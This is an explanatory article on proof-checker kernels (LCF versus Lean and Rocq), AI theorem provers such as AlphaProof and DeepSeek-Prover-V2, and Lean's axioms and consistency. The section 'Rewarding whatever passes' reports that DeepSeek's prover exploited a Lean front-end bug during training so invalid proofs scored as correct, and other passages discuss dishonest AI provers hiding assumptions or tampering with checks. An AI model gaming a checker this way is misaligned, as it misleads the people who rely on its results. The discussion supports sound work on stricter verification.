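
### Milner's protected theorems

The other design began as a way to save memory. In 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a computer that could address little more than one megabyte, and dozens of people shared it. Paulson writes that proofs soon filled the memory. For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to have the system carry out each proof step and then discard it. Michael Gordon later compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who erases the beginning of a proof to make room for the end.

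If the system discards the proof, it needs another way to ensure that there was one. Milner solved this by giving theorems their own data type and letting only the kernel create values of that type. A user can copy a theorem, store it or pass it to a program, but can only get a new one by calling one of the kernel's functions. Each of these functions is a rule of inference or an axiom of the logic.

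Modus ponens, for example, becomes a function that takes two theorems and returns a third. In OCaml, a language descended from the ML that Milner's group created for this purpose, it might look like this:

```
let mp (Theorem s) (Theorem t) =
  match s with
  | Implies (a, b) when a = t -> Theorem b
  | _ -> failwith "mp: the theorems do not fit together"
```

The function looks inside the first theorem. If it has the form "if a then b", and the second theorem is a, the function returns the theorem b. In any other case it fails and returns nothing. (A real kernel also keeps a list of assumptions with each theorem, which this sketch leaves out.)

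The label `Theorem` is available only inside the kernel. If a tactic contained the code `Theorem (Equals (Zero, One))`, it would not compile. Tactics can be arbitrarily long, clever or buggy because they can only create theorems by calling the kernel's functions.

The small theorem about modus ponens takes five calls in a system of this kind, though the exact rules vary:

| Call to the kernel | Theorem it returns |
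|---|---|
| `assume` p | p, assuming p |
| `assume` p → q | p → q, assuming p → q |
| `mp` on the previous two theorems | q, assuming p and p → q |
| `discharge` p → q | (p → q) → q, assuming p |
| `discharge` p | p → (p → q) → q |

Here the reasoning is a series of calls, and after the last one only the theorem in the bottom row needs to stay in memory. In Lean the same reasoning is a term, which exists before the kernel starts checking.

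Isabelle's kernel implements a small general logic called Pure, in which users can set up other logics. Most people use higher-order logic, or HOL, which consists of axioms and definitions on top of Pure. Stübinger (2025), in *Theorem Prover Lab*, emphasises that nothing about HOL is built in. Appel and colleagues built a checker for proof-carrying code that works similarly, although it checks finished proofs. Its logic is a list of declarations, one of which introduces modus ponens as a function that takes a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A and returns a proof of B.

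### What an outsider can recheck

With Lean or Rocq, a sceptic can ask for the proof term and run a different checker on it. Lean has an export program that writes out every definition, statement and proof in the kernel's language, so the other checker need not share any code with Lean. The export program doesn't have to be reliable, because the checker will reject a garbled proof, and a reader can notice a garbled statement when the checker prints it back.

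By default, the LCF architecture doesn't produce a certificate for anyone else to check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel, as Paulson puts it. The sceptic can rerun the proof, but only in the same system.

LCF-style systems can record the steps of a proof, and the record serves as a certificate. Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf published a proof checker for Isabelle's general logic in 2021. But Paulson says in *Partial answers to some old questions about proof assistants* (2021) that certificates are extremely large, so some people prefer to do without them. Certificates also have no agreed format, so they don't help when different parts of a proof come from different systems, as happened in Flyspeck, the project that proved the Kepler conjecture.

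This difference matters more when the prover might be dishonest. A proof term is data, and a checker reads it without running any of it. A proof in an LCF-style system is a program that runs next to the kernel, and only the programming language stops it from tampering with the protected type. That protection is fine for a colleague's proof, but for code from an untrusted AI system, the judge would have to know that the language has no loopholes. One participant in a Hacker News discussion points out that even Rust, a language famous for its safety, has a known hole in its type system. A judge could forbid the language's risky features or insist on a recorded proof, but either takes extra work.

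### How much each design costs

Paulson thinks proof terms are a waste of space. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so he sees no point in storing tens of megabytes of "giant terms that denote nothing".

Some Lean users replied on Hacker News that he had misunderstood what Lean does. Once the kernel has checked a theorem's proof term, later proofs use only the statement, so the kernel can discard the proof after each theorem, much as Milner's system discarded its work after each step. One of them guessed that the LCF approach saves some constant proportion of the memory, which mattered more in the 1980s than it does now. In another comment, a user conceded that Lean uses a lot of memory but attributed nearly all of it to code outside the kernel.

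The reply seems right for proofs made up of many separate theorems, such as the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 29,500 of them. The kernel needs only one theorem's proof term at a time. Milner's approach would still be better for a single theorem with an enormous proof, because Lean has to build the whole term before the kernel can check it.

The designs also differ in how much computation the kernel does. A Lean proof can leave a long computation to the kernel, which keeps the proof short but makes the equality test what Paulson calls "a heavy computational burden". HOL Light's kernel does hardly any computation by itself, so a tactic has to spell out each step of a calculation as an inference. This could be slow, and for Flyspeck a developer first built a special engine to handle a large set of linear inequalities. He had proved the engine correct, but no machine had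 checked the proof. He wrote on Hacker News that Alexey Solovyev later redid this part using only HOL Light's ordinary kernel, which he took as evidence that a simple kernel can be fast.

Appel and colleagues faced a related choice between short proofs and a simple checker. Proofs are much shorter if they leave out details that a checker can infer, but inferring them makes the checker more complicated. They chose a very simple checker and accepted somewhat larger proofs. Writing out every detail naively could have made proofs exponentially longer, so they stored repeated parts only once. They also passed proofs to the checker as a ready-made data structure, so it needed no code to parse text.

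### Kernel sizes

People often say that Lean has a small kernel, but it's surprisingly hard to find out how small. In Dvořák (2025), in *Trusted codebase size*, Martin Dvořák tells other Lean users that people keep asking him for a number and he doesn't have one. Floris van Doorn replied with a guess of 20,000 lines, and added that nobody had designed the kernel to be as small as possible or drawn a sharp line around it. Broekhoff puts it at about 6,500 lines of C++. Here are the available figures:

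| Checker | Approximate lines of code | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light's kernel | 500 | a commenter on Hacker News |
| Appel and colleagues' checker, without the safety specification | 800 | their totals, subtracted |
| The same checker with its specification | under 2,700 | Appel and colleagues |
| nanoda and lean4lean, two independent checkers for Lean | 6,000 to 8,000 each | van Doorn |
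| Lean's own kernel | 6,500 or 20,000 | Broekhoff; van Doorn |
| Rocq's kernel | 20,000 of OCaml and 10,000 of C | Broekhoff |

The figure for nanoda and lean4lean includes code for printing statements in readable form, so a bare checker would be smaller. The rows aren't strictly comparable, since a line of one language can do more than a line of another. Even so, HOL Light's kernel is at most a tenth the size of Lean's on either count. A careful reader could get through 500 lines in a day or two, but most people who say they trust a 20,000-line kernel are relying on whoever has read it.

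Line counts also leave out the software a kernel depends on. HOL Light's 500 lines rely on the OCaml compiler to protect the theorem type, and the compiler is much larger than any kernel in the table. To reduce this dependence, Appel and colleagues used no software libraries and kept their checker small enough to inspect in machine language.

### Paulson's case for smaller kernels

Paulson returned to the subject in July 2026, after Ramana Kumar had used a bug in Lean's kernel to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. In his Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but asks why systems like Lean need so much inside the kernel. In a sentence quoted on Hacker News, he writes that "only the proof calculi that have proof objects" seem to need this.

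For example, Rocq's kernel accepts recursive functions directly, so it also needs code to check that they terminate. Lean translates them into recursors outside the kernel, but its kernel still has to generate the recursors and compute with them. In HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL, a tool outside the kernel constructs each recursive function from simpler definitions and proves that it satisfies the intended equations. This takes more work, but a bug in the tool can at worst make the construction fail, whereas the same bug inside a kernel could make a false statement provable.

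One commenter suggests that proof terms push code into the kernel because a system that keeps its proofs has to stop them from becoming absurdly large. If a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 listed every step of the addition, a proof that relied on a serious computation would be unmanageable. Writing `rfl` and letting the kernel do the addition keeps the proof much shorter. A system that discards each step as it goes doesn't have this problem, so its kernel can stay simple.

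Paulson also doubts that mathematicians need the richer type theory. *Why don't you use dependent types?* (Paulson, 2025) describes ALEXANDRIA, a project that tested how far Isabelle's simpler logic could go. He expected to reach a limit, but the team formalised a series of advanced results, including Grothendieck schemes, a modern construction in algebraic geometry that some of his colleagues had considered out of reach. He recalls only a couple of proofs that needed stronger axioms, both of theorems about set theory.

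People who work with type-theory kernels have several answers. Andrej Bauer argued on the blog Mathematics and Computation in 2016 that computation is as basic as deduction and needs no justification in terms of anything else. Every logic already relies on some computation, because applying a rule means substituting one expression into another. On this view, computation belongs in a kernel. Others want their proofs and definitions to also run as programs. A commenter on Paulson's side replied that Isabelle can also export programs, without proof terms.

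Patrick Johnson asked in *Inductive constructions* (2022) why Lean's kernel supports inductive types in general, when a few basic ones might be enough to build the rest. Carneiro replied that eight would do, but that several of Johnson's own constructions didn't compute the way the originals do. Another participant, Chris B, said that in Lean 3 a hidden translation from complicated types to simpler ones had tended to become visible to users. He also thought that anyone who trusts the theory behind a few inductive types has already accepted most of what the general version needs.

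Paulson's argument about safety is the stronger one. Carneiro's answer shows only that a kernel for Lean's logic could in principle be simpler than the current one, and Chris B's objections are mainly about convenience. But someone judging an AI system's proof today is likely to receive it in Lean. Lean's proof term can at least be rechecked with a program that different people wrote, which is possible in an LCF-style system only if somebody has recorded the proof.

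### When a check runs out of time

Even a correct kernel may fail to finish checking a proof. Early type theories used a notion of equality that no program could fully decide, and Paulson recalls that around 1990 their designers switched to a weaker notion so that type checking would always end. Lean's version still doesn't guarantee this. In an argument that Broekhoff explains, Carneiro takes any computer program M and constructs a Lean expression that keeps unfolding as long as M runs and reduces to a fixed value if M stops. A kernel that could always decide whether the expression equals this value could also decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved no program can do.

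The expression depends on a contradictory assumption, so ordinary mathematics is unlikely to contain it. A milder problem can arise without such an assumption. The kernel may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. The user then has to mention B in the proof.

In both cases, the kernel's equality test can miss terms that are equal according to the logic, but if the program is correct, it never treats terms as equal when the logic does not. (Lean 4 recognises a few equalities that Carneiro's 2019 rules lacked, so its kernel has to be compared with an updated set of rules.) A true theorem may therefore need a different proof before the kernel accepts it, but the missed equalities don't help a false statement get accepted.

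A check that runs out of time or memory also accepts nothing, because the kernel accepts a theorem only at the last step. Lean's kernel takes the current list of accepted theorems and a proposed new one, and returns either a longer list or an error. If someone stops it halfway, it returns neither, and the list doesn't change. In an LCF-style system, an unfinished call has not produced a theorem. An AI prover can waste a judge's computer time with a proof that takes too long to check, but it can't get a theorem accepted that way, provided the judge's software treats a missing answer as a rejection.

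## AI provers that answer to a kernel

A kernel can check an AI system's finished proof just as it checks a person's. It can also check millions of attempts during training, so that the system learns from the ones that pass. Without a kernel, developers training a model on mathematics have to compare its final answers with known solutions or rely on a grader that sometimes makes mistakes. A kernel needs no known solution, so it can check a proof of something nobody has proved before.

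Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025), Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe how they built it and how it did on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students.

### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. Its 3-billion-parameter neural network takes Lean's current list of goals and produces tactics to try next, along with an estimate of how many steps remain. Lean runs each tactic, and AlphaProof discards those that fail. For each of the others, Lean returns a new list of goals, which goes back to the network.

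The result is a branching tree of partial proofs that is much too big to explore completely. AlphaProof decides where to look next by giving each tactic a score. Leaving out one small adjustment, the score is

Q + c × π × √(tries of all tactics here) / (tries of this tactic + 1)

Q is at most 1 and is higher when fewer steps seem to remain. π is the probability the network gave the tactic, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and AlphaProof has made 16 tries from some point in a proof, 15 with tactic A and one with tactic B. A has a Q of 0.5 and a π of 0.6, so it scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.65. B has a Q of 0.4 and a π of 0.2, so it scores 0.4 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.8. AlphaProof tries B next, even though A has the higher Q, because it has tried B far less often.

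Some tactics split a goal in two, as `apply And.intro` did in the earlier example, and then AlphaProof has to prove both parts. It prioritizes whichever unproved part looks harder. This makes sense because a proof of the easy part is no use if the hard part can't be proved.

### Eighty million practice problems

The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 examples of tactics that people had used in Mathlib. To do more than imitate people, it needed problems to practise on, and people had written far too few in Lean.

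The team therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model translated about one million problems, each in several ways, into about 80 million formal statements.

Many of the translations were wrong. On a test set of 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right on its first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. These errors hardly matter for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check the attempt without anyone knowing the intended meaning.

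During the main phase of training, a scheduling program assigned statements to AlphaProof and chose at random whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. The program prioritised new statements and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and allowed more search time for statements AlphaProof had failed to solve before.

AlphaProof's reward is −1 for each tactic, which encourages short proofs. It discards failed attempts, even those with a single gap, so the network learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted and from human examples in Mathlib, which make up 10% of the mix.

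As a final check on each proof, the ordinary Lean program also runs on a file containing the full statement and proof. Another command confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check is necessary because AlphaProof's search uses temporary axioms as placeholders for unfinished parts, and a leftover placeholder could otherwise make an incomplete proof look complete.

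The main phase took about 80,000 days of computing on TPUs, Google's AI chips, equivalent to running 4,000 of them for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days.

### Training on variants of one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further on that one problem. Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, then builds on the most promising ones to produce hundreds of thousands of related statements. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these and the original problem until it finds a proof or runs out of time. Many of the variants may be false or pointless, but Lean's checks again determine which attempts are worth learning from.

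Hubert and colleagues measured how much this helps on three sets of problems formalised by experts: the high-school competition problems in miniF2F, 258 past Olympiad problems, and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | miniF2F | Past Olympiads | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
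| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The extra training took 500 TPU-days for each of the 258 Olympiad problems, or about 129,000 TPU-days in total, which is more than the main phase of training. Checking the resulting proofs takes almost no compute by comparison, so a judge needs far less compute than Google used.

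### The 2024 Olympiad

The team froze AlphaProof before the organisers released the 2024 problems. The results were as follows:

| Problem | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | algebra | AlphaProof solved it |
| 2 | number theory | AlphaProof solved it |
| 3 | combinatorics | unsolved |
| 4 | geometry | AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved it |
| 5 | combinatorics | unsolved |
| 6 | algebra | AlphaProof solved it |

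Only five human contestants solved problem 6. The combined system's four solutions earned 28 of the 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed two to three days of extra training for each of its three problems, far longer than contestants get.

Human experts wrote the formal statements of the five problems outside geometry. The Olympiad judges advising the team had said they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, and contestants also receive the problems in their own language. The experts did not manage to formalise problem 5 on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator produced correct versions of problems 1, 2 and 6, which AlphaProof went on to solve.

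Several problems require an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that…". Gemini proposed 500 answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to refute them. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers then graded the formal proofs and gave each full marks.

A translation error would have been harmless in training, but on the exam it might have led AlphaProof to solve an easier problem than the one set. The result therefore depended on the experts' translations as well as on the kernel.

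### Models that write whole proofs

Many later provers are language models that write an entire proof as text before the checker runs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, has 671 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as AlphaProof. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained.

The team first asked DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, to plan a proof in ordinary language and outline it in Lean. The outline breaks the theorem into smaller claims and uses the placeholder `sorry` in place of each proof. Lean normally accepts a file containing `sorry` with a warning, so that people can work on the rest. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters then tried to prove each claim. When it had proved them all, the team joined the pieces into a full proof and used it, together with DeepSeek-V3's plan, as a training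 example.

The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 if it didn't. The training method compares the 32 attempts at the same problem and makes the model more likely to write proofs like the successful ones. If all 32 fail, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from, so the team chose problems that were hard but within reach.

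The model solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems with up to 8,192 attempts per problem. The failed attempts don't weaken the proof that finally passes. Hubert and colleagues report that the model solved 5.3% of a set of Putnam problems, while AlphaProof solved 56.1% of the same set.

Other systems use teams of agents that build libraries of definitions and lemmas. Buzzard reports on Xena that the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Axiom's system proved it within Tau Ceti, an AI-written library of Lean code. The file with the theorem's statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of that library. Axiom's prover has also led Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems, with 264 solved.

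### Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

The Fermat proof also came from a team of agents. Most of the mathematics behind Wiles's proof was missing from Mathlib, so the agents had to define the necessary objects and prove basic facts about them first. Anthropic reports that in early attempts the agents quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

The project succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a group at Columbia University, helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can prove a statement by assuming simpler ones that nobody has proved yet, which then become new tasks for other agents. This allowed dozens of agents to work at once. People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, but the agents wrote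 all the mathematics and the rest of the Lean code. The agents produced about six billion tokens of output.

The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, since work on a false lemma is wasted. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case would work. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. The reviews saved time, but the correctness of the theorem never depended on them. If every reviewer had missed the mistake, the agents would have spent hours trying to prove a false lemma, and the kernel would have rejected every attempt.

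Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved on the evening of the eleventh day. It had checked each proof separately, assuming the statements that proof relied on, so the check was not yet complete. In principle, the reasoning could have been circular, with lemma A relying on lemma B and B relying on A. One agent suggested that, until somebody had ruled this out, the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

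The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project. This rules out circular reasoning, because Lean has to accept a theorem before another proof can use it. They also ran comparator, a tool that compared the theorem with a reference statement based only on Mathlib and rechecked the whole proof with Lean's kernel, and nanoda, one of the independent checkers mentioned earlier, slightly modified to run faster. Both tools accepted the proof.

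Anthropic also asked Buzzard to look at the code. He first put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because code from an AI system could in theory delete his files. When his machine ran out of memory, he told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it gave him temporary access to the machine with 96 cores. A full build takes almost six hours on a machine of that size, which is long for one theorem but much less than the eleven days dozens of agents needed to write the proof.

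Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a post on Buzzard's blog, that the code itself "probably has little ongoing value", since nobody seriously doubted the theorem and mathematicians want libraries they can build on. Claude gives some of the reasons in its own assessment, which Anthropic published. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file, and about a fifth of all the lines are copies. Updating to a newer version of Lean changed 26% of the proof files. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore most of this, although the repetition probably adds to the hours of compiling.

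Smaller projects cost much less. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### New theorems with formal proofs

A checker's result matters more when the theorem is new. Avigad and colleagues write that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem now seems correct beyond much doubt, even though its proof in ordinary language is "mostly incomprehensible". That confidence comes mostly from the Lean version.

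Later in 2026, AI systems settled several other famous problems and supplied formal proofs, the Riemann hypothesis among them. Three more examples are:

- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** This conjecture held that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's system refuted it in October with a machine-checked Lean proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).
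- **VP ≠ VNP.** This is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that no computation with only polynomially many additions and multiplications can produce the permanent of a matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant. Both came with Lean versions, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).
- **The invariant subspace problem.** In December, Anthropic posted a counterexample by Claude, a bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space that maps no closed subspace into itself apart from the two trivial ones. A formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

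Formal proofs can also help during research. Anthropic writes that Claude often formalises a new result while working on it, and appears to use the partial proofs to test its ideas, much as it would use a numerical simulation.

### Rewarding whatever passes

Training against a checker rewards anything the checker accepts. If the checker accepts only valid proofs, the model gets better at proving theorems. If the checker has a flaw, a model that makes millions of attempts may stumble on it, and training will then make the model more likely to exploit it. Since a fake proof earns the same reward as a real one, this can happen without the model intending to cheat.

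In May 2025 Lean users found that at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs were invalid, one from miniF2F and two from the Putnam problems. The fault, summarised in Rute's *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025), was in Lean's front end, the code that reads a user's text and prepares it for the kernel. Under certain conditions, the version of Lean that DeepSeek used didn't report a gap in a proof and dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel. DeepSeek's software seems to have received no error message and counted the proof as correct.

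The kernel never accepted any of these proofs, because it never received them. DeepSeek's checking software had taken the absence of an error message as approval. Rute noted that a separate program that rechecks stored theorems would also have missed the problem by itself, because Lean hadn't stored these theorems. Checking which axioms each theorem used would have revealed it, since Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist.

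Ren and colleagues at DeepSeek reported as "an unexpected finding" that the 7-billion-parameter model had solved 13 Putnam problems that the much larger model couldn't. They credited a distinctive technique in the smaller model's proofs, which they saw as a new skill. Rute pointed out that this technique was also one way to trigger the fault. The 13 proofs were not necessarily all invalid, but people had good reason to check every one.

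Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the fault when Rute wrote his summary. He advised DeepSeek to recheck all its proofs and report any changes to its scores, and he expected the miniF2F score to fall by only one problem. George Tsoukalas, who verifies results for the Putnam benchmark, had received the proofs and was going to check them one by one.

The damage to the scores was probably small. The lesson about training is more worrying, because nobody had asked the model to look for bugs and it found one that may have been unknown to Lean's developers.

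People in the Lean community disagreed about how to prevent this. The pseudonymous user GasStationManager (2025), who started the discussion *A more robust RL pipeline?*, argued there that checkers will always have some bugs and that training should be designed to reveal them. One proposal was to mix statements known to be false into the training data, or to include both a statement and its negation. If the checker accepts the model's proof of a false statement, or its proofs of both a statement and its negation, the checker must be faulty.

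Rute doubted that this would catch everything, since a language model may not try to prove something that is obviously false. GasStationManager warned that if developers throw out each model that falls into a trap, they may end up with one that still exploits bugs but has learned to avoid the traps. AlphaProof already does part of this test during training, when it tries to disprove some statements that it has proved. But it never returns to a statement after disproving it, so a false disproof could go unnoticed.

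GasStationManager also tried using language models as a second judge, without access to Lean. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both spotted the gap in DeepSeek's invalid miniF2F proof, but both also rejected a valid proof that used complicated tactics. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but a language model judge can still be persuaded, a problem that a kernel avoids. Such a judge would be more useful for flagging suspicious proofs for closer inspection than for overruling the kernel.

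Rute thought the better remedy was to make the checking itself stricter. A small, carefully inspected program would confirm that the theorem exists, that its statement hasn't changed and that it uses only permitted axioms. He was willing to let training use a faster check if the final results went through the strict one. GasStationManager wanted the safest possible check during training too. GasStationManager's policy seems wiser for a system that people intend to rely on, because a final check can remove fake proofs from the published results, but by then the model has already learned to write them.

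## The axioms and the logic that a kernel assumes

Even a kernel without bugs shows only that a theorem follows from the kernel's logic and axioms. If Lean's logic contained a contradiction, every statement would have a proof, and a correctly implemented kernel would accept those proofs.

### Lean's three axioms

Most of Lean's logic consists of the rules for types and functions described earlier. Three axioms come on top of these.

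*Propositional extensionality*, or `propext`, makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. "n is even" and "n + 1 is odd" are different claims, but each implies the other, so one can replace the other inside any statement in a proof.

`Quot.sound` lets a Lean user treat different things as equal. Day 4 and day 11 of a month fall on the same weekday, because 4 and 11 leave the same remainder when divided by 7. A user can define a *quotient*, here a type of numbers that keeps track only of this remainder, and `Quot.sound` makes 4 and 11 equal in it. Lean's textbook also uses it to define unordered pairs, so that {a, b} equals {b, a}. `Quot.sound` also implies that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. For example, the function that takes n to n equals the function that takes n to 0 + n.

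`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one member and returns a member, even if the proof doesn't show how to find one. For example, it can be used to define a function that undoes f, where f never gives the same output for two different inputs. For each b, the new function uses choice to pick an a with f(a) = b if one exists, and returns a fixed default if not. No program can do this in general, so Lean requires users to mark such definitions as `noncomputable`.

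Together the axioms imply the law of excluded middle, which says that every proposition p is either true or false. The argument, known as Diaconescu's theorem, is short:

1. Let U contain every proposition x for which "x = True, or p" holds. Let V contain every x for which "x = False, or p" holds.
2. U contains True and V contains False, so neither is empty. Use choice to pick a member u of U and a member v of V.
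3. If p is true, every proposition belongs to both U and V, so U and V are equal. Choice then picks the same member from each, and u = v.
4. By the definitions of U and V, either p is true, or u is True and v is False. If u is True and v is False, they differ, so by step 3 p must be false.

Mathematicians rely on this law whenever they argue by contradiction, so theorems that use `Classical.choice` are extremely common.

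### What an axiom audit reports

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. A proof of 1 + 1 = 2 can do without any. For `nextOdd`, a function from the Lean manual that finds the next odd number and comes with a proof that it works, Lean prints:

```
'nextOdd' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
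```

A judge can read the list as follows:

| What the list contains | What it means |
|---|---|
| nothing, or only the three axioms above | the theorem follows from Lean's standard logic |
| `sorryAx` | the theorem or one of its lemmas has an unfinished proof |
| any other name | usually, someone added an axiom, and the theorem depends on it |

(An exception to the last row is an axiom that older versions of Lean list when a proof relies on compiled code.)

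`sorryAx` is the axiom behind the placeholder `sorry`, and it can prove anything. Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. According to the Lean manual, the marks appear even if the theorem depends on an unfinished lemma, which is why the audit matters.

A custom axiom is harder to judge, since it can look reasonable and still cause a contradiction. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual gives an example from programming. In many languages, a function that works on lists of every type, such as one that reverses a list, gives the same result whether it is applied before or after changing each item. Someone might add this property to Lean as an axiom. But excluded middle allows a function that returns the empty list if the items are natural numbers and otherwise leaves the list alone. If a list has one item that isn't a natural number,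 replacing the item with 42 and then applying the function gives the empty list, but applying the function first gives a list containing 42. The axiom implies that these two results are equal, so it contradicts the rest of Lean.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof's five main theorems use only the three standard axioms. The whole project contains 15 axioms, all from Lean's core.

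An axiom audit can't find assumptions that are stated in the theorem itself. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, proves a theorem that takes excluded middle as a hypothesis, and Lean correctly reports that the theorem uses no axioms. This hypothesis is easy to see, but a dishonest prover could use a hypothesis to assume the hardest part of a problem.

### Relative consistency and inaccessible cardinals

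A theory is *consistent* if it contains no proof of a contradiction. Checking proofs one by one could never establish this, so logicians usually prove *relative consistency*, a result of the form "if theory B is consistent, so is theory A". They translate everything in A into objects of B and show that A's rules still hold, so any contradiction in A would give one in B.

For Lean, B is a form of set theory. The usual foundation of mathematics is ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). The translation turns a type into a set and a function type into a set of functions. A true proposition becomes a fixed one-element set, and a false one becomes the empty set. Two propositions that imply each other therefore become the same set, as `propext` requires. A proof of `False` would have to be an element of the empty set, which is impossible.

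Lean's universes are the difficult part. `Type` has to become a set so large that forming functions or subsets inside it never leads outside it, and ZFC can't prove that such a set exists. The translation gets these sets from *inaccessible cardinals*. A cardinal is the size of a set, and an uncountable cardinal κ is (strongly) inaccessible if it meets two conditions:

- a set smaller than κ always has fewer than κ subsets;
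- combining fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, always gives a set smaller than κ.

The size of the set of natural numbers meets both conditions, because a finite set has finitely many subsets and the union of finitely many finite sets is finite. It is excluded only because an inaccessible cardinal must be uncountable. nLab's *inaccessible cardinal* explains that the sets built before stage κ satisfy all the axioms of ZFC by themselves. This is why ZFC can't prove that inaccessible cardinals exist.

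Set theorists accept inaccessible cardinals for reasons that fall short of proof. ZFC already assumes that an infinite set exists, since operations on finite sets could never produce one, and assuming an inaccessible cardinal repeats this step at a higher level. Inaccessible cardinals are also among the weakest of the *large cardinal* axioms, and decades of work with much stronger ones have led to no known contradiction. Some algebraic geometers use an equivalent assumption under the name of Grothendieck universes.

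Carneiro proved in his 2019 thesis that Lean is consistent if ZFC stays consistent after adding, for every whole number n, the axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals. In the abstract, which Broekhoff reproduces, Carneiro calls this "a relatively weak large cardinal assumption" and says that it's optimal. Lean can construct models of ZFC with any given finite number of inaccessible cardinals, so a contradiction in the set theory would also give one in Lean. The two theories are therefore *equiconsistent*, meaning that either both are consistent or neither is. Each Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals.

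Lean has changed since the 2019 proof, which Carneiro says in *Lean4Lean* is "no longer directly applicable" to Lean 4, mainly because of nested inductive types and a new equality rule for structures. Later work by Ullrich covers some of the changes. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says the worries about nested types are exaggerated, because the theory behind them always seemed plausible to him and he thought bugs were more likely in the complicated bookkeeping that implements it. The Lean and Mathlib communities pointed out when they certified the Riemann proof that newer checkers with a soundness proof relative to set theory also address the gap left by the 2019 proof.

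### A consistent theory can still be wrong

Two equiconsistent theories can prove different theorems. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the example of adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" to ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the new theory is too, but it proves something false.

For many theorems this makes no difference. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, some particular numbers a, b, c and n would violate it, and Lean could check them by arithmetic. If Lean also had a proof of the theorem, it would be inconsistent. So if Lean is consistent, a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem guarantees that it's true. Logicians call statements that a single calculation could refute Π₁ statements, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) uses the same fact about them. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π₁ statement.

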